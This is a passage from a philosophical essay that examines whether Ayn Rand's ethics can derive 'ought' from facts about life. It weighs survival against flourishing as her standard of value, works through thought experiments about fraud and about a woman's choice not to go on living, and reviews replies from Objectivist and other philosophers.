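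But Rand also says that she does not mean "a momentary or a merely physical survival", and that a person who abandons reason becomes "subhuman". Long shows that even these remarks are hard to classify. Rand immediately adds that the subhuman life is short, so her complaint may be only that it does not last. Her clearest statement in favor of flourishing is that reason, purpose and self-esteem are "the means to and the realization of" one's own life. If they are the realization of life, they seem to be part of the goal.

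Her novels favour flourishing more strongly. In *Atlas Shrugged*, the hero, John Galt, says he will kill himself if his enemies torture Dagny Taggart, the woman he loves, to make him cooperate. When one of them asks whether he wants to live, he replies, "I want it so passionately that I will accept no substitute." The substitute is life on his enemies' terms, which would still be survival. Another character, Cherryl Taggart, kills herself after discovering that the husband she admired is a fraud. According to Long, the novel presents her suicide as self-preservation.

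Salmieri thinks Rand's novels and essays fit together because her view developed. In her first novel, the heroine wants to build aluminium bridges and scarcely thinks about what they are for. At the beginning of *Atlas Shrugged*, a railway executive likewise separates "the best within us" from business and earning a living. By the end he has concluded that they are the same. On this account, the creative work that Rand's heroes love for its own sake is also what keeps human beings alive, which explains why she writes about survival in such exalted terms. Galt's threat to kill himself is harder to explain this way.

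According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rand believed she held a single view, in which survival is the goal, a moral life is the only way to achieve it over a full lifespan, and happiness accompanies it. Others, including Moen, make happiness the ultimate purpose instead. Whether her writings contain one consistent view matters less for the is-ought gap than whether either reading would support her ethics.

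### What each reading costs

An advantage of the survival reading is that its standard is factual. We can find out whether smoking shortens life without first agreeing about what makes life good, and Mozes, who defends this reading in a reply printed with Long's *Reason and Value*, compares moral judgments to medical ones. The disadvantage is that the standard gives us only rules for living longer. If a drug would give Ruth two more years but stop her from enjoying music again, the standard seems to imply that she should take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some dictators have protected themselves very well by terror and bribery, and Mao lived to eighty-two.

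The flourishing reading avoids these results, since a tyrant's life is not a good example of human flourishing. But calling a life "properly human" already expresses a value judgment. People reason and cooperate, but they also lie, and lying is as distinctively human as mathematics. If we count honesty but not deceit as part of a properly human life, we have put honesty into the standard ourselves. We can then validly conclude that people ought to be honest, but we have not derived this from facts about life alone.

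Rand therefore faces a dilemma, because she needs a standard as factual as survival that yields requirements as demanding as those of flourishing. Her followers have tried hardest to meet both needs in the case of fraud.

### The fake gold mine

Peikoff once described to Rand a scheme for selling shares in a gold mine that did not exist. In his account, quoted by Long, she showed him how each lie would require others until he was trapped in his own deceptions. Peikoff elaborated on this in a later book. Anyone who knows about mining, the country where the mine is supposed to be, or the swindler's spending habits may expose him, so he has to tell each of them a different story. If he spends the money without being caught, the thinking that led him to the first fraud will probably lead him to another. Peikoff concludes that the swindler may succeed for a time but must fail in the end.

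The argument works fairly well against a career of fraud. If each scheme carries a 5% risk of exposure, someone who carries out twenty has a 64% chance of being exposed at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), while someone who carries out one and stops has only a 5% chance.

Long doubts that one successful fraud has to lead to another, or that this would be a good objection if it did. Astronauts and entrepreneurs also take risks, and success encourages them to take more, but Rand admired them. The argument also seems to condemn lies that Objectivists accept. Undercover police officers have to tell many lies and keep them consistent, yet Peikoff says lying to protect oneself from criminals is perfectly moral. One of the heroes of *Atlas Shrugged* runs a long and successful financial deception against the villains.

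Long's deeper objection is that fear of exposure is the wrong reason to be honest. Howard Roark, the architect in Rand's novel *The Fountainhead*, refuses to cheat his clients because he does not want to live by exploiting people, not because he might forget which lies he had told them.

If survival is the standard of value, it can even count in favour of fraud. Suppose a man will die within a year without an operation he cannot afford, but would live for ten years with it. He can pay for it by selling shares in a fake mine. If the risk of exposure is 5%, and exposure would take five years off his life, that risk shortens his life by three months on average, while the operation adds nine years. On the survival reading, it is hard to see why he should not commit the fraud.

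Peikoff would reply that the man should not be calculating this way. People have to plan over a lifetime, and nobody can keep in mind all the effects of every choice. So we need principles, which condense much experience into a form we can remember and use.

This defence has some force, because the man who estimates the risk at 5% also wants the money, and swindlers probably tend to overrate their cleverness. If so, people who never commit fraud may live longer than people who decide each time. But this justifies a strict rule only for people whose judgment is worse than the rule. It does not show that the rule is right when someone has good evidence that breaking it will save his life. Long makes the same objection to rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that generally produce the most happiness. If happiness is the point, it is unclear why anyone should follow a rule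 when breaking it would produce more.

In *The Winnowing of Ayn Rand* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Long observes that working, even at a job one hates, is ordinarily a better way to survive than searching gutters for discarded lottery tickets. That is a good reason not to spend one's days searching gutters, but no reason to walk past a winning ticket that happens to be lying there. A fraud one could safely commit would be much like that ticket.

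### Mozes on the indirect needs of survival

Mozes thinks that critics such as Long have too narrow an idea of what survival requires. A car's engine fails without its cooling system, even though that system does not turn the wheels. Likewise, he says, a lion's mane cushions blows to the head when lions fight, so it helps him survive even though it might seem to contribute only to living a full lion's life. A lion without a mane is worse off even if he never receives such a blow, because he has lost some protection.

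The lion's mane is a less helpful example than Mozes supposes, because field studies suggest that lionesses prefer males with darker manes. The mane, like the salmon's spawning, may therefore serve reproduction as much as survival. But his general point is sound, since something can protect an animal's life even if the animal never needs it.

He applies this to human psychology, arguing that because people survive by reason, they also need whatever keeps their reason working. Without a purpose they stop using their minds fully, and without self-esteem they lose the motivation to think. On his account, "survival qua man" means acting in ways that one can rationally expect to keep one alive, so a swindler who lives to eighty-five was lucky.

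These claims about what helps people live longer need checking. In *A Philosophy for Living on Earth*, Saint-André (1993) raises this problem for David Kelley, another Objectivist philosopher, who had argued that people must satisfy needs for self-esteem, friendship and aesthetic enjoyment. Saint-André asks whether anyone would die sooner without them. If long life is the test, he suggests, we should study what the longest-lived people value. Such a study might support friendship, since lonely people tend to die younger. It would be surprising if it supported honesty in every transaction as strongly, and it could show only what usually helps.

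Mozes has two arguments against fraud that do not depend on the cheat being caught. The first is that cheats can safely deal only with people who are unlikely to notice, and these people have the least to offer. This also explains why undercover officers may lie. Criminals have already chosen force over trade, so an officer who deceives them loses nothing he could have gained by dealing honestly. But Mozes recognises that this argument applies only to habitual dishonesty. The man who needs the operation can go back to trading honestly with intelligent people as soon as he recovers.

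Mozes's argument against committing even a single fraud relies on self-esteem. Someone who has adopted honesty as a principle judges himself by it, so even one fraud will make him think less of himself. He will then have to spend time and energy repairing his self-esteem, or make excuses that will probably lead him to cheat again. Roark does not calculate before each contract, because honesty has become part of his character. He adopted the principle because he understood its benefits.

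This is plausible as psychology, but it depends on which principle a person has adopted. If the sick man's principle has always been "be honest unless your life depends on a lie", he can commit the fraud without violating it, and so without losing self-esteem. Mozes cannot easily say that this principle is worse for survival than strict honesty, because the two differ only where honesty would be fatal. Mozes allows that someone in a lifeboat may use force against an innocent person if he would otherwise die. He thinks such emergencies are too rare to matter much, but people who cannot afford medical treatment are not rare.

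Long replies by imagining a pill that would make people's self-esteem depend on usually, not always, following moral rules. If the only objection to an occasional fraud is the damage to self-esteem, people would have no reason to refuse the pill. Long thinks a virtuous person would refuse it. His example probably won't persuade someone who is sure that survival is the only standard, but it shows that Mozes's argument does not match what Rand admired in her heroes.

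Galt's threat to kill himself causes similar trouble. Mozes says that people need to care passionately about something to stay motivated, and that someone who does will occasionally risk or give up his life for it. Mozes thinks the risk is worth taking because people without strong attachments do worse in the long run. On this view, Galt would lose the will to go on if he let his enemies torture Dagny. Long replies that Galt would still live longer than if he killed himself, and that if losing the will to live were the whole problem, Galt should welcome a pill that made him forget her torture.

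Long concludes that Mozes's position is unstable because either survival or a person's values must take priority when the two conflict. If survival takes priority, the example of the man who sells shares in the fake mine is a problem again. If the person's values take priority, survival is no longer the ultimate end, even though the person first adopted those values to survive.

Mozes also replies that a person's values become part of his life, so asking whether he could survive better without them is like asking whether he could survive better without breathing. Long objects that this cannot be true of all a person's traits, because then nobody could lose weight or learn Arabic without failing to survive, and a wicked man would have to preserve his wickedness. If Mozes counts only the traits that help a person stay alive, he must exclude honesty in the cases where it does not help. To keep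 it, he would have to add that certain traits are worth having for their own sake, which is the flourishing reading.

Salmieri, whose standard is also survival, starts from the way human beings in general stay alive, which is by thinking and producing. He claims only that immorality drains or distracts from that process, not that an immoral person will probably die young. This makes it easier to criticise the swindler, who lives on what other people produce. Rand said that looters survive only because of their victims. If everybody lived by fraud there would be nothing to steal, but it does not follow that one swindler among many producers will starve. Salmieri would have to add that each person ought to survive in the way that sustains human beings in general, and facts about how people survive do not include that "ought".

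### What "properly human" adds

Den Uyl and Rasmussen take flourishing as the standard. Kelley, in a review quoted by Bidinotto, explains that they thought "mere" survival would not support much of an ethical code. On their view, to flourish is to live well by realising a wide range of human capacities, and reason is part of the goal as well as a means to it. They now call their position individualistic perfectionism. AdamSmithWorks' *Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen on Ayn Rand* introduces it as a view that diverges from Rand's and fills some gaps in hers.

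The sick man gains nine years from the fake gold mine, but he lives them at other people's expense. If justice is part of flourishing, the fraud makes his life worse as a human life, even if he is never caught and never feels guilty.

It is difficult to show that justice is part of flourishing. In a 1999 article that Mozes discusses, Rasmussen says that human nature supports a general list of goods, including health, intellectual ability, honour and justice, but that the weight of each varies from person to person. Ruth can therefore give music more weight than a judge would. Mozes objects that Rasmussen gives no argument that these goods make a life better. Kelley similarly asks how we can determine what flourishing involves. Appealing to human capacities does not settle the question, since people also have a capacity for deceit, which a swindler realises more fully than most of us.

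Salmieri adds that people who use flourishing as their standard may read their own prejudices into nature. Aristotle thought the best human lives were those of philosophers and statesmen, and that slaves and craftsmen existed partly to make such lives possible. Salmieri doubts that anything in Aristotle's method could have shown him his mistake. Rand's requirement that every virtue help people survive is supposed to prevent such mistakes.

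It does not seem to have prevented it in Rand's own case, because she condemned homosexuality as immoral. Salmieri thinks she was wrong, and says such questions depend partly on psychological research. He can fairly claim that a standard tied to survival at least tells us what evidence to look for. But the research could show only what effects a way of life has. We would still have to decide how much a small effect on survival should count against a happy relationship.

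Long defends Rasmussen's list differently. He argues that we can use it without first proving it from observation. In his view, we can start from moral beliefs that seem true, look for conflicts among them, and revise them until they fit together. He thinks anyone who doubts that justice belongs on the list should say why. He defends flourishing as the goal in the same way, arguing that it fits our other moral beliefs better than bare survival does.

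Long counts the moral appeal of flourishing as evidence that it is our natural end. This is a reasonable method in ethics, and most moral philosophers use something like it, but someone who uses it has given up trying to derive values from facts about life alone. Long's account of a properly human life also depends on a value judgment. He agrees with Aristotle that human beings are animals who reason and talk with one another, and concludes that someone who robs or deceives others lives a less human life than someone who persuades them. Even if we accept this description, a swindler, like O'Neil's burglar, can ask why it should bother him. Long answers that reason is what each person most fundamentally is, so a life guided by it is most truly the person's own. But the swindler also reasons and talks with others, and to say that he reasons in the wrong way, we have to add that conversation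 ought to be honest.

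## Why anyone must choose to live

Whether Rand's standard is survival or flourishing, it seems to guide only people who want to live. Rand accepted this and held that every moral requirement depends on a basic choice to live. In her view, ethics tells people who have made this choice how to carry it out. This raises the question of whether someone who chooses not to live has made a mistake.

### "You must, if"

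Rand discusses the choice most directly in her essay "Causality Versus Duty", part of which the Ayn Rand Institute reprints. She tells of an old woman who, when a man insists that she has got to do something, answers that there is nothing she has got to do except die. Rand agrees. We face many "musts", she says, but they all have the form "You must, if", where the "if" stands for a goal that someone has chosen. You must eat if you want to survive, and you must work if you want to eat. Rand then applies the formula to ethics: "If he does not choose to live, nature will take its course."

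The same view appears in other Objectivist writings. Galt tells his listeners that they do not have to live. Nathaniel Branden, a psychologist who helped Rand found the Objectivist movement, wrote in an essay she approved that a man who does not wish to hold life as his goal is free not to. In *Instrumentalist Egoism* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Huemer infers that for Rand nature sets no goals, and that we can criticise an action only for failing to fit the goals the person has chosen. Rasmussen replied in the same discussion that the essay does not require this reading.

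However, Rand and her followers sometimes criticize the choice not to live. Long points out Rand's obvious contempt for people who would make it. Peikoff says that someone who threw away his life without cause would belong on "the lowest rung of hell", although he also holds that the choice whether to live comes before morality.

An imaginary case can help test these views. Helen is calm and in good health, and has no false beliefs about herself or her future. She knows she can expect a fairly pleasant old age with some loneliness, and she would still prefer not to go on living. Her case leaves out illness and error so that we can ask whether the preference itself is a mistake. Real people who think about suicide are seldom like her. David Kelley (2010), in *Choosing Life*, a lecture he first gave in 1999, notes that most suicides result from depression, which doctors can and should treat.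 He thinks someone in that condition needs help recovering what he cared about, and that moral arguments are beside the point.

### Free, commanded or unavoidable

O'Neil reduces the basic reasoning of Rand's ethics to this argument:

1. Every human being needs value system x in order to survive.
2. You are a human being.
3. Therefore you should adopt value system x.

The argument lacks the premise that you ought to do what your survival requires. O'Neil thinks Rand cannot supply it, for the same reasons that raised problems for basic prescriptions in general.

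If Helen is free to reject the premise, we can replace it with "you wish to survive" and read the conclusion as a conditional ought. The argument is then valid, but it does not apply to Helen, and for everyone else the whole code depends on a wish. If Helen ought to accept the premise, that claim rests on a more basic "ought", and we can ask why she should accept that one. If she cannot reject the premise, the word "ought" has no use. Rand cannot accept this third option anyway, because she distinguishes people from plants by their power to act for their own destruction.

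O'Neil finds a similar difficulty in Rand's claim that people choose whether to be rational. If the choice between reason and unreason is not itself rational, he says, morality rests on an accident. If choosing unreason is always irrational, nobody can freely choose evil, although Rand believes that people do. The second half of this objection is weak because it assumes that a person can choose freely only when reason approves the choice. O'Neil's own burglar is a counterexample, since he steals while agreeing that he ought not to.

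Mises avoids the dilemma by claiming less. He too thought that human beings live by choice, but he took ultimate ends as given and did not try to justify them. A praxeologist could tell Helen only what she would be giving up, by her own ranking. If "nature will take its course" is Rand's final answer, her ethics gives Helen no more guidance than Mises's economics does. The philosopher Neera Badhwar argues, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, that Rand's answer in effect grants Hume's point that pure reason cannot ground ethics.

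Some of Rand's defenders accept that the choice to live comes first but deny that this makes her ethics subjective. Tibor Machan (2006), in *Reply to Douglas B. Rasmussen, "Rand on Obligation and Value"*, says that values which depend on this choice are agent-relative, and he cites Rand's phrase "objectively conditional". This describes her view fairly and matches the sense in which Mozes calls facts about means objective. But O'Neil's complaint concerned the choice itself, and Machan's distinction gives nobody a reason to choose to live.

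The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the choice to live lies outside morality, nobody can do wrong by choosing death, even out of cowardice or to escape a responsibility. And if people need morality only for long-term survival, a suicide bomber does no wrong in killing others. The philosopher Darryl Wright replied that a bomber who chooses death for no good reason shows something defective or corrupt in his character. But if the choice expresses corruption, it seems to be immoral after all. And as the encyclopedia points out, the main objection to the bombing is what it does to the victims.

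Helen is no danger to anyone, but her case raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose she has promised to repay a neighbour next week. Rand says we must honour the obligations we choose. Yet if every obligation depends on the choice to live, this one lapses when Helen chooses not to live, even though the neighbour still needs the money.

Moen calls the conflict between the choice to live and the authority of morality "the problem of subjectivity". He examines four attempts to solve it before offering his own.

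### Rasmussen on life as a value before choice

Rasmussen denies that morality depends on the choice to live. In a 2002 article that Moen quotes, he argues that life is a value because of what it is, not because we choose it. On his reading of Rand, choosing to live means committing ourselves to what we ought to do anyway. This addresses the objection that people could opt out of morality. Helen cannot opt out, because her obligation does not come from her choice, and her promise to the neighbour presents no special difficulty either.

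Rasmussen then has to explain where the obligation comes from. One of his arguments is that our nature sets our ultimate value, because life is an end in itself, which a living thing maintains by constant action. Moen replies that this is a biological claim. If it describes our involuntary processes, such as digestion, it doesn't establish what we should do, since a thing is not right merely because our bodies prompt us to do it. If it means that all our deliberate actions aim at life, it is false, and ethics would have no role if it were true.

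Rasmussen also argues that choice exists because living things need it, so life is the source of choice, not the reverse. Moen accepts this but thinks it trivial, because the fact that we must make choices to live doesn't settle whether we should live. Rand claims that life and death are the fundamental alternative, and Wright similarly replies that facing an alternative usually raises the question of which option to choose.

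Kelley thinks it is backwards to say that we ought to live because living is our natural function, as supporters of this approach do. Our capacities to think, eat and produce are means to survival, and exercising them has value only if survival already has value for us. One might answer that some capacities are worth exercising for their own sake, such as Ruth's ability to play music. That gives Ruth a reason to live, but the reason comes from music and would not apply to someone who no longer cared to play.

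In his contribution to Cato Unbound, Long offers Rasmussen some help. He argues that saying something is good for an organism only states a fact. Eating Long might be good for a shark, but this gives Long no reason to approve of it. Once he recognises that he is the organism, though, he finds it hard to see how he could remain neutral about what is good for it.

Most of us could not remain neutral, but the case of Helen shows that the argument has two readings. If "good for" an organism means "helps to keep it alive", Helen can agree that food is good for the organism she is and still not want that organism to survive. If it means "gives her a reason to want it", she cannot consistently agree and remain indifferent, but then the claim is not a neutral fact, and someone has to show that it is true of her. Long prefers flourishing to survival as the standard, which makes the second reading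 more natural but does not prove it.

Rasmussen allows that dying can be better when a person has no chance of living a life proper to a human being. This seems humane, but it means that the value of life depends on flourishing. He can tell Helen that a properly human life is still open to her and that she ought to live it. If she asks why she ought to live a life she does not want, he needs the premise that everyone ought to flourish, which is the more basic "ought" that O'Neil demanded.

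Den Uyl and Rasmussen (2024) and Roger Bissell, another writer on Rand, recently debated what to call a good that someone does not pursue. Kelley had given the example of pepper spray, which would help a gazelle among lions. Gazelles cannot pursue it, so for them it is a potential value but not an actual one. He likewise holds that life is not a value to someone who does not pursue it. Bissell also distinguishes potential from actual values and treats the connection between them as "only derivative and secondary". Den Uyl and Rasmussen object that potential values could then never help us decide what we should actually value.

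This is a good objection, because an ethics ought to give grounds for telling people that they neglect something worth having. Kelley can answer it in ordinary cases. A smoker who wants to live already has an end that makes his health worth pursuing, even if he ignores it. Helen has no such end. Den Uyl and Rasmussen are right that an ethics limited to actual values offers her no guidance, but that lack of guidance does not prove that there is something she should value.

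### Branden on contradiction

Branden accepted that ethics rests on a choice, but he did not think that this weakened its authority. As long as someone acts and values things, he wrote, refusing to hold man's life as the standard is a logical contradiction. He gave few details, so Moen relies on a reconstruction by Rasmussen, who rejects the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person cannot value anything without valuing whatever makes valuing possible.
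2. Life makes valuing possible.
3. So a person who values anything, including not living, values life.

Nozick's example of cancer and its cure already counts against the first premise, but Moen grants the premise for the sake of argument. He points out that the conclusion is still too weak, since it requires a person to value life only to some extent. A hedonist, who seeks as much pleasure as possible, may love life because it contains all his pleasures and still make pleasure his ultimate end without contradicting himself.

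A defender could say that anyone who does not choose life in effect chooses death. Moen answers that by this reasoning a hedonist could accuse Rand of choosing pain, because she does not make pleasure her ultimate value. That accusation would be unfair, and so is the accusation that a hedonist chooses death.

Helen does choose death, so Branden's charge of contradiction should fit her better than it fits the hedonist. Suppose she wants to finish mending a friend's clock this week, so she values staying alive this week. But O'Neil observes that a choice can concern only the future, since a person who is choosing is already alive and cannot choose to have been otherwise. Wanting to live through this week but not through next year is therefore no more contradictory than wanting to stay at a party until ten. Helen can agree with Branden that she depends on life whenever she acts, because this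 is true and does not commit her to acting for as long as possible.

### Smith and Khawaja on a choice like a logical axiom

In *Viable Values* (2000), the philosopher Tara Smith calls the choice to live "prerational", meaning that standards of rationality presuppose the choice and so cannot be used to judge it. Irfan Khawaja, in *Comments on Tara Smith's Viable Values* (2000), thinks that she answers objections to this idea one by one without quite explaining it, and he proposes his own explanation.

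Khawaja begins by defining a need as a conditional necessity. For example, if I need to eat, I have to find food, and if I have to find food, I need knowledge. He argues that we have needs at all because a living thing must keep acting in order to exist. He means that the need to stay alive explains all the others, and he warns against reading his argument as the claim that we can value things only while we are alive.

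Khawaja then separates two worries about resting morality on a choice. One is that people could escape morality by not choosing. The other is that the choice must be arbitrary because nobody can give a reason for it. He answers both by comparing the choice with Aristotle's principle of non-contradiction, which says that nothing can both have and lack the same property at the same time and in the same sense.

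The principle of non-contradiction is a statement of fact about the world, not a command to think, and it guides only people who choose to think. Someone who gives up thought altogether escapes its guidance, but cannot object to it and so does not threaten it. Khawaja calls a choice arbitrary if it ignores an established principle for deciding between the options. Accepting non-contradiction is not arbitrary in this sense, because no more basic principle could decide whether to accept it.

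According to Khawaja, the choice to live works in the same way. Life requires constant action, but this fact guides only those who choose to live. Someone who makes this choice but refuses the necessary means is inconsistent, while someone who rejects it altogether gives up goal-directed action and any legitimate claim to evaluate things by a standard. A person can therefore escape the requirements of life only by leaving the activity in which objections arise.

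The comparison fails because a person who has stopped thinking cannot argue, but Helen, who does not want to go on living, still can. She can also compare reasons, make plans and mend the clock. Khawaja says that anyone who denies that life is conditional becomes unable to pursue goals, but Helen accepts that she would die if she stopped doing what her life requires. She will lose the ability to act only when she dies, and that loss is an effect of her choice, not a flaw in her reasoning.

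Moen makes a related objection to Khawaja's account, in which a person either makes life the ultimate value or does not value it at all. Moen argues that most people value life and many other things without ranking life above the rest. Allan Gotthelf, another philosopher who defends Rand, objects on different grounds. He argues that axioms are facts we discover, but in Rand's view obligations are not built into reality, so we cannot discover that the choice to live is obligatory.

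Khawaja's answer to the charge of arbitrariness also applies equally to ultimate ends other than life. If a choice is arbitrary only when it ignores a more basic principle, then no choice of an ultimate end can be arbitrary, even the choice of collecting stamps. To exclude such ends, Khawaja would have to show that only life can be an ultimate end, and the comparison with logic does not show this.

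His view requires only that Helen's means be consistent with her ends, and she meets this requirement because she has given up the end. Khawaja may be right that her choice does not undermine moral norms for those who live by them, just as people who dislike chess do not refute its rules. But it also follows that the norms have no authority over her.

### Gotthelf on a choice that is neither necessary nor optional

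Gotthelf agrees that nothing makes the choice to live necessary. People have free will, so nothing causes them to make it, and morality cannot require it because morality arises only after the choice is made. But he denies that this makes the choice optional, because he thinks the term does not apply to it.

In support, he gives the example of choosing between vanilla and chocolate ice cream, an ordinary optional choice. Someone who has good reason to buy ice cream can choose either, because both serve that purpose equally well. Calling a choice optional presupposes such a purpose, and the choice to live has none. He adds that after an ordinary choice the person still exists, whichever option he took.

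Moen thinks this relies on too narrow a meaning of "optional". We also call a choice optional when a person can take either alternative and neither is required, and the choice to live is optional in that sense if Gotthelf is right about it. Moen also denies that a choice is optional only if the person survives it, since some choices about euthanasia seem optional. And Gotthelf overlooks people who choose a different ultimate end and stay alive, as Kantians and utilitarians do.

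Gotthelf's last argument bears most directly on Helen. He says that anyone who consciously asks whether to go on living is already asking how living relates to an ultimate value they hold. Unless that value has become unachievable, the only reasonable answer is "yes, of course". The basic choice not to live is therefore "simply a shutting down", not something people deliberate about. He suggests that if nobody shuts down without first acting against their own life, nobody leaves the moral realm without guilt, but he leaves open whether this is so.

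This describes some people well. A man who gradually stops looking after himself may never decide to die, and we can criticise the earlier steps while he still wants to live. But Helen has not drifted like this, and she is deliberating. Gotthelf has to say that because she deliberates, she must already hold life as her ultimate value, but it is not clear why that follows. She may be asking whether the years ahead contain anything she wants, and she can ask that without assuming that life is her ultimate value.

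Moen objects that "yes, of course" restates the conclusion without arguing for it. But he likes another remark of Gotthelf's, that we have "all the reason in the world" to live. If we have such reasons, they might support the choice to live, and that choice would then not be fundamental.

### Kelley on the content of a life

Kelley asks whether life is a value because we choose it or we choose it because it is a value. As a matter of theory, he gives the first answer. He compares ethics with rules of health, which apply only to people who wish to be healthy, and says that if someone is indifferent to living, "from a moral standpoint there is nothing more to be said."

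He does not think this leaves us free to choose any ultimate end. He argues that someone who chose golf, chocolate éclairs or a proletarian revolution would be acting on a whim, because only life can be an ultimate value. Life or death is the fundamental alternative, in his view, so other goods matter only for their effect on life. Moen replies that this shows only that other values presuppose life, not that life is the highest value.

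The larger and better part of Kelley's lecture is about how the choice to live appears in ordinary life. The encyclopedia objects that most of us never make this choice. It argues that we live by default, because nature gives us desires for food and safety, and that we learn not to hit other children long before we consider whether to go on living. Kelley answers that a person who chooses to live is choosing to continue a particular life, with its work, friendships, memories and unpaid bills, rather than choosing life in the abstract.

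He asks his listeners to imagine a map with a line tracing everywhere they have been, thick along the daily commute and thin for one trip to France. No two people would draw the same line. To find what matters most within a life, he suggests taking any action and repeatedly asking what it is for. Someone might attend a lecture to improve at her job, and care about the job because she loves the work. When she says she wants something for its own sake, she has reached one of her core purposes. People choose to live by keeping up these purposes and renewing their commitment to them.

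On this account, Ruth has chosen to live without ever having thought about it, and she chose again when she drove to her daughter's birthday dinner. This is much more believable than a single decision at the beginning of moral life. It also explains why the choice is not arbitrary, since people want to live for the things life offers.

But the explanation changes the role of life in the theory. Kelley says that the value of your life is no different from the values that make it worth living. If so, "life is the ultimate value" means that Ruth's music, family and faith are together what she lives for. That is close to Long's inclusive end, and it does not make survival the standard for judging them. To restore Rand's standard, Kelley would have to show that anyone who keeps up these purposes has thereby accepted that she should judge each of them by what it contributes to her survival.

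Kelley has more to offer Helen than the other Objectivists do. He once saw a poster called "50 Reasons for Living", which listed such things as balloons, hugs and Thanksgiving. He found it sentimental but thought it reflected a truth, that meaning comes from things we find satisfying in themselves. A friend who followed his approach would ask Helen what she used to love and try to interest her in it again. This might well make her want to live. If it did not, Kelley would not accuse her of a mistake.

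### Moen's appeal to happiness

Moen asks why pointing to ice cream and flowers should help anyone choose life if life's value did not depend on happiness. He finds the same idea in Smith, who says that reason cannot appraise the choice to live, but also that suicide could be rational in some conditions. She refers to the amount of unhappiness or pain in the world. Moen thinks these remarks make sense if we are judging life by a further standard.

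Moen himself proposes that choosing to live is rational if a person has reason to expect more happiness than unhappiness, and irrational if she has reason to expect the reverse. He supports this with cases in which a choice affects happiness and survival differently. In one, a patient about to have surgery can buy an anaesthetic for $5. Without it the operation will be agonising, but it will succeed just as well and leave no lasting psychological harm. The patient clearly has a reason to buy the anaesthetic, though it will not extend his life. In another case, a medicine would add two or three months to the two years a patient has left, but it would cost three-quarters of his salary and make him constantly nauseous. Moen thinks the patient should refuse it if the poverty and nausea were bad enough.

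These cases, like that of the dying woman given morphine, show that pain matters apart from its effect on how long we live. They do not show that happiness is the only thing that matters, since someone might also endure the nausea to live to see a grandchild born.

One objection is that Moen has only added a step to the regress, because we can ask why happiness is valuable, just as we asked about life. Moen replies, first, that we readily distinguish lives worth living from lives that are not, but do not distinguish in the same way between happiness worth having and happiness that is not. Second, he says, Rand asks us to choose life from among many possible ends, whereas we recognise that happiness is better than suffering without having to choose to see it that way.

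Another objection is that appealing to happiness makes ethics a matter of feeling, a view Rand strongly opposed. Moen responds with Rand's distinction between a standard and a purpose. Happiness is the purpose, and life is the standard by which we should decide what to do. People may become happy by aiming at life, just as an archer has to aim above the bull's-eye to hit it and a jogger who runs for his health has to concentrate on getting up the hill.

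Rand held that emotions follow from value judgments. Imagine someone who grew up believing that homosexuality is disgraceful, and whose best friend tells him that he is gay. If he acts on his disgust, he may lose a good friendship. If he reconsiders that belief, his feelings may gradually change. Feelings are therefore a poor guide even to future happiness, and something outside them, such as the requirements of life, may be a better one.

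Whether it is better depends on psychology, as Moen admits. But even if it is, life has authority as a standard only because it leads to happiness. When we can see that it does not, as in the case of the expensive medicine, Moen sets it aside. His solution therefore keeps the words "life is the ultimate value" but makes life a rule of thumb for reaching happiness. For the same reason, only the prospect of happiness, not the standard of life, can give Helen a reason to live.

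It is also doubtful that Moen has closed the is-ought gap. He starts from the claim that happiness is better than suffering. If this describes how people respond to the two, it is a fact, but it supports only a conditional ought whose end nearly everyone shares. If it means that happiness really is better, it is a value judgment, and his argument assumes it. Moen concedes that no argument could bring a being who did not see that happiness is better into the realm of values. He can fairly claim that far fewer people are exempt from ethics under his version than under Rand's. Even the suicide bomber is bound if he would rather be happy than suffer, though it is not obvious that his own happiness is what makes killing others wrong.

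Moen's rule also seems too strict. A woman with a painful illness may expect more unhappiness than happiness and still want to see her children grow up. By his rule she is irrational to choose to live, but most of us would think her children are an excellent reason to live.

Helen, by contrast, expects more happiness than unhappiness, so Moen has to call her preference irrational. But he asks her to recognise that happiness is better than suffering, and she does. If she is going to live, she would rather be happy. Her choice, however, is between a fairly happy life and no experience at all. Comparing happiness with suffering does not settle that choice, so Moen needs the further premise that happiness is worth staying alive for.

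Moen could reply that anyone who really knows what happiness is like sees that it is worth having, and that Helen must have lost sight of this. He might be right. But Helen has no false beliefs about what her life will contain, so if she is wrong, it is about how much that life is worth. Moen has to assume that she is wrong about this, because nothing in his description of happiness proves it.

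## Rothbard's argument that denying the value of life refutes itself

Moen has to assume that Helen, who would rather not go on living, is wrong about what her life is worth. Murray Rothbard thought he could prove that life is an ultimate value for everyone, whatever they say about it. He argued that people who deny the value of life contradict themselves, because they have to be alive to deny it.

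### Where the method works

The method is strongest in defending the claim that people act, the starting point of praxeology. As Rothbard pointed out, a critic of this claim is already using an argument as a means to an end. The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe adds in *Economic Science and the Austrian Method* that the critic also gives up whatever else she could have been doing and may fail to convince anyone, both of which are features of action.

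The argument succeeds because denying something is a way of acting, so the critic cannot deny anything without acting, whatever she thinks about action. But this does not prove the whole axiom, which Linsbichler (2024), in *What Rothbard could have done but did not do*, explains as the claim that human beings, and only human beings, at least sometimes behave purposefully. The critic's denial shows only that one person has acted once. We have excellent reasons to think that other people act too, but they do not come from her contradicting herself.

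Philosophers also disagree about what such arguments can establish. J. L. Mackie distinguished claims that cannot be true from claims that conflict only with our asserting them. One of his examples of the first kind, which *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth* repeats, is "John knows that John knows nothing". "I am not speaking" is of the second kind, because it can be true as long as I stay silent. According to Coady (2025), in *Mackie and Boyle on Self-Refutation*, Mackie held that self-refutation arguments do not establish necessary truths. If he was right, showing that nobody can deny a claim without contradiction does not show that the claim had to be true.

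Rothbard used the method more freely. He held that a proposition becomes an axiom if its opponents use it while trying to refute it. In an essay that Mises Daily reprints, he applies similar reasoning to determinism, the view that prior causes fix everything we think and do. Rothbard says that when determinists try to convince other people, they rely on those people being free to accept or reject what they hear. A determinist can easily reply that hearing a good argument is one of the causes that change people's minds. A critic who denies that people act has no similar reply. So the method works only if denying a claim requires the claim to be true, and sometimes the two sides disagree about whether it does.

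### Crusoe and the mushrooms

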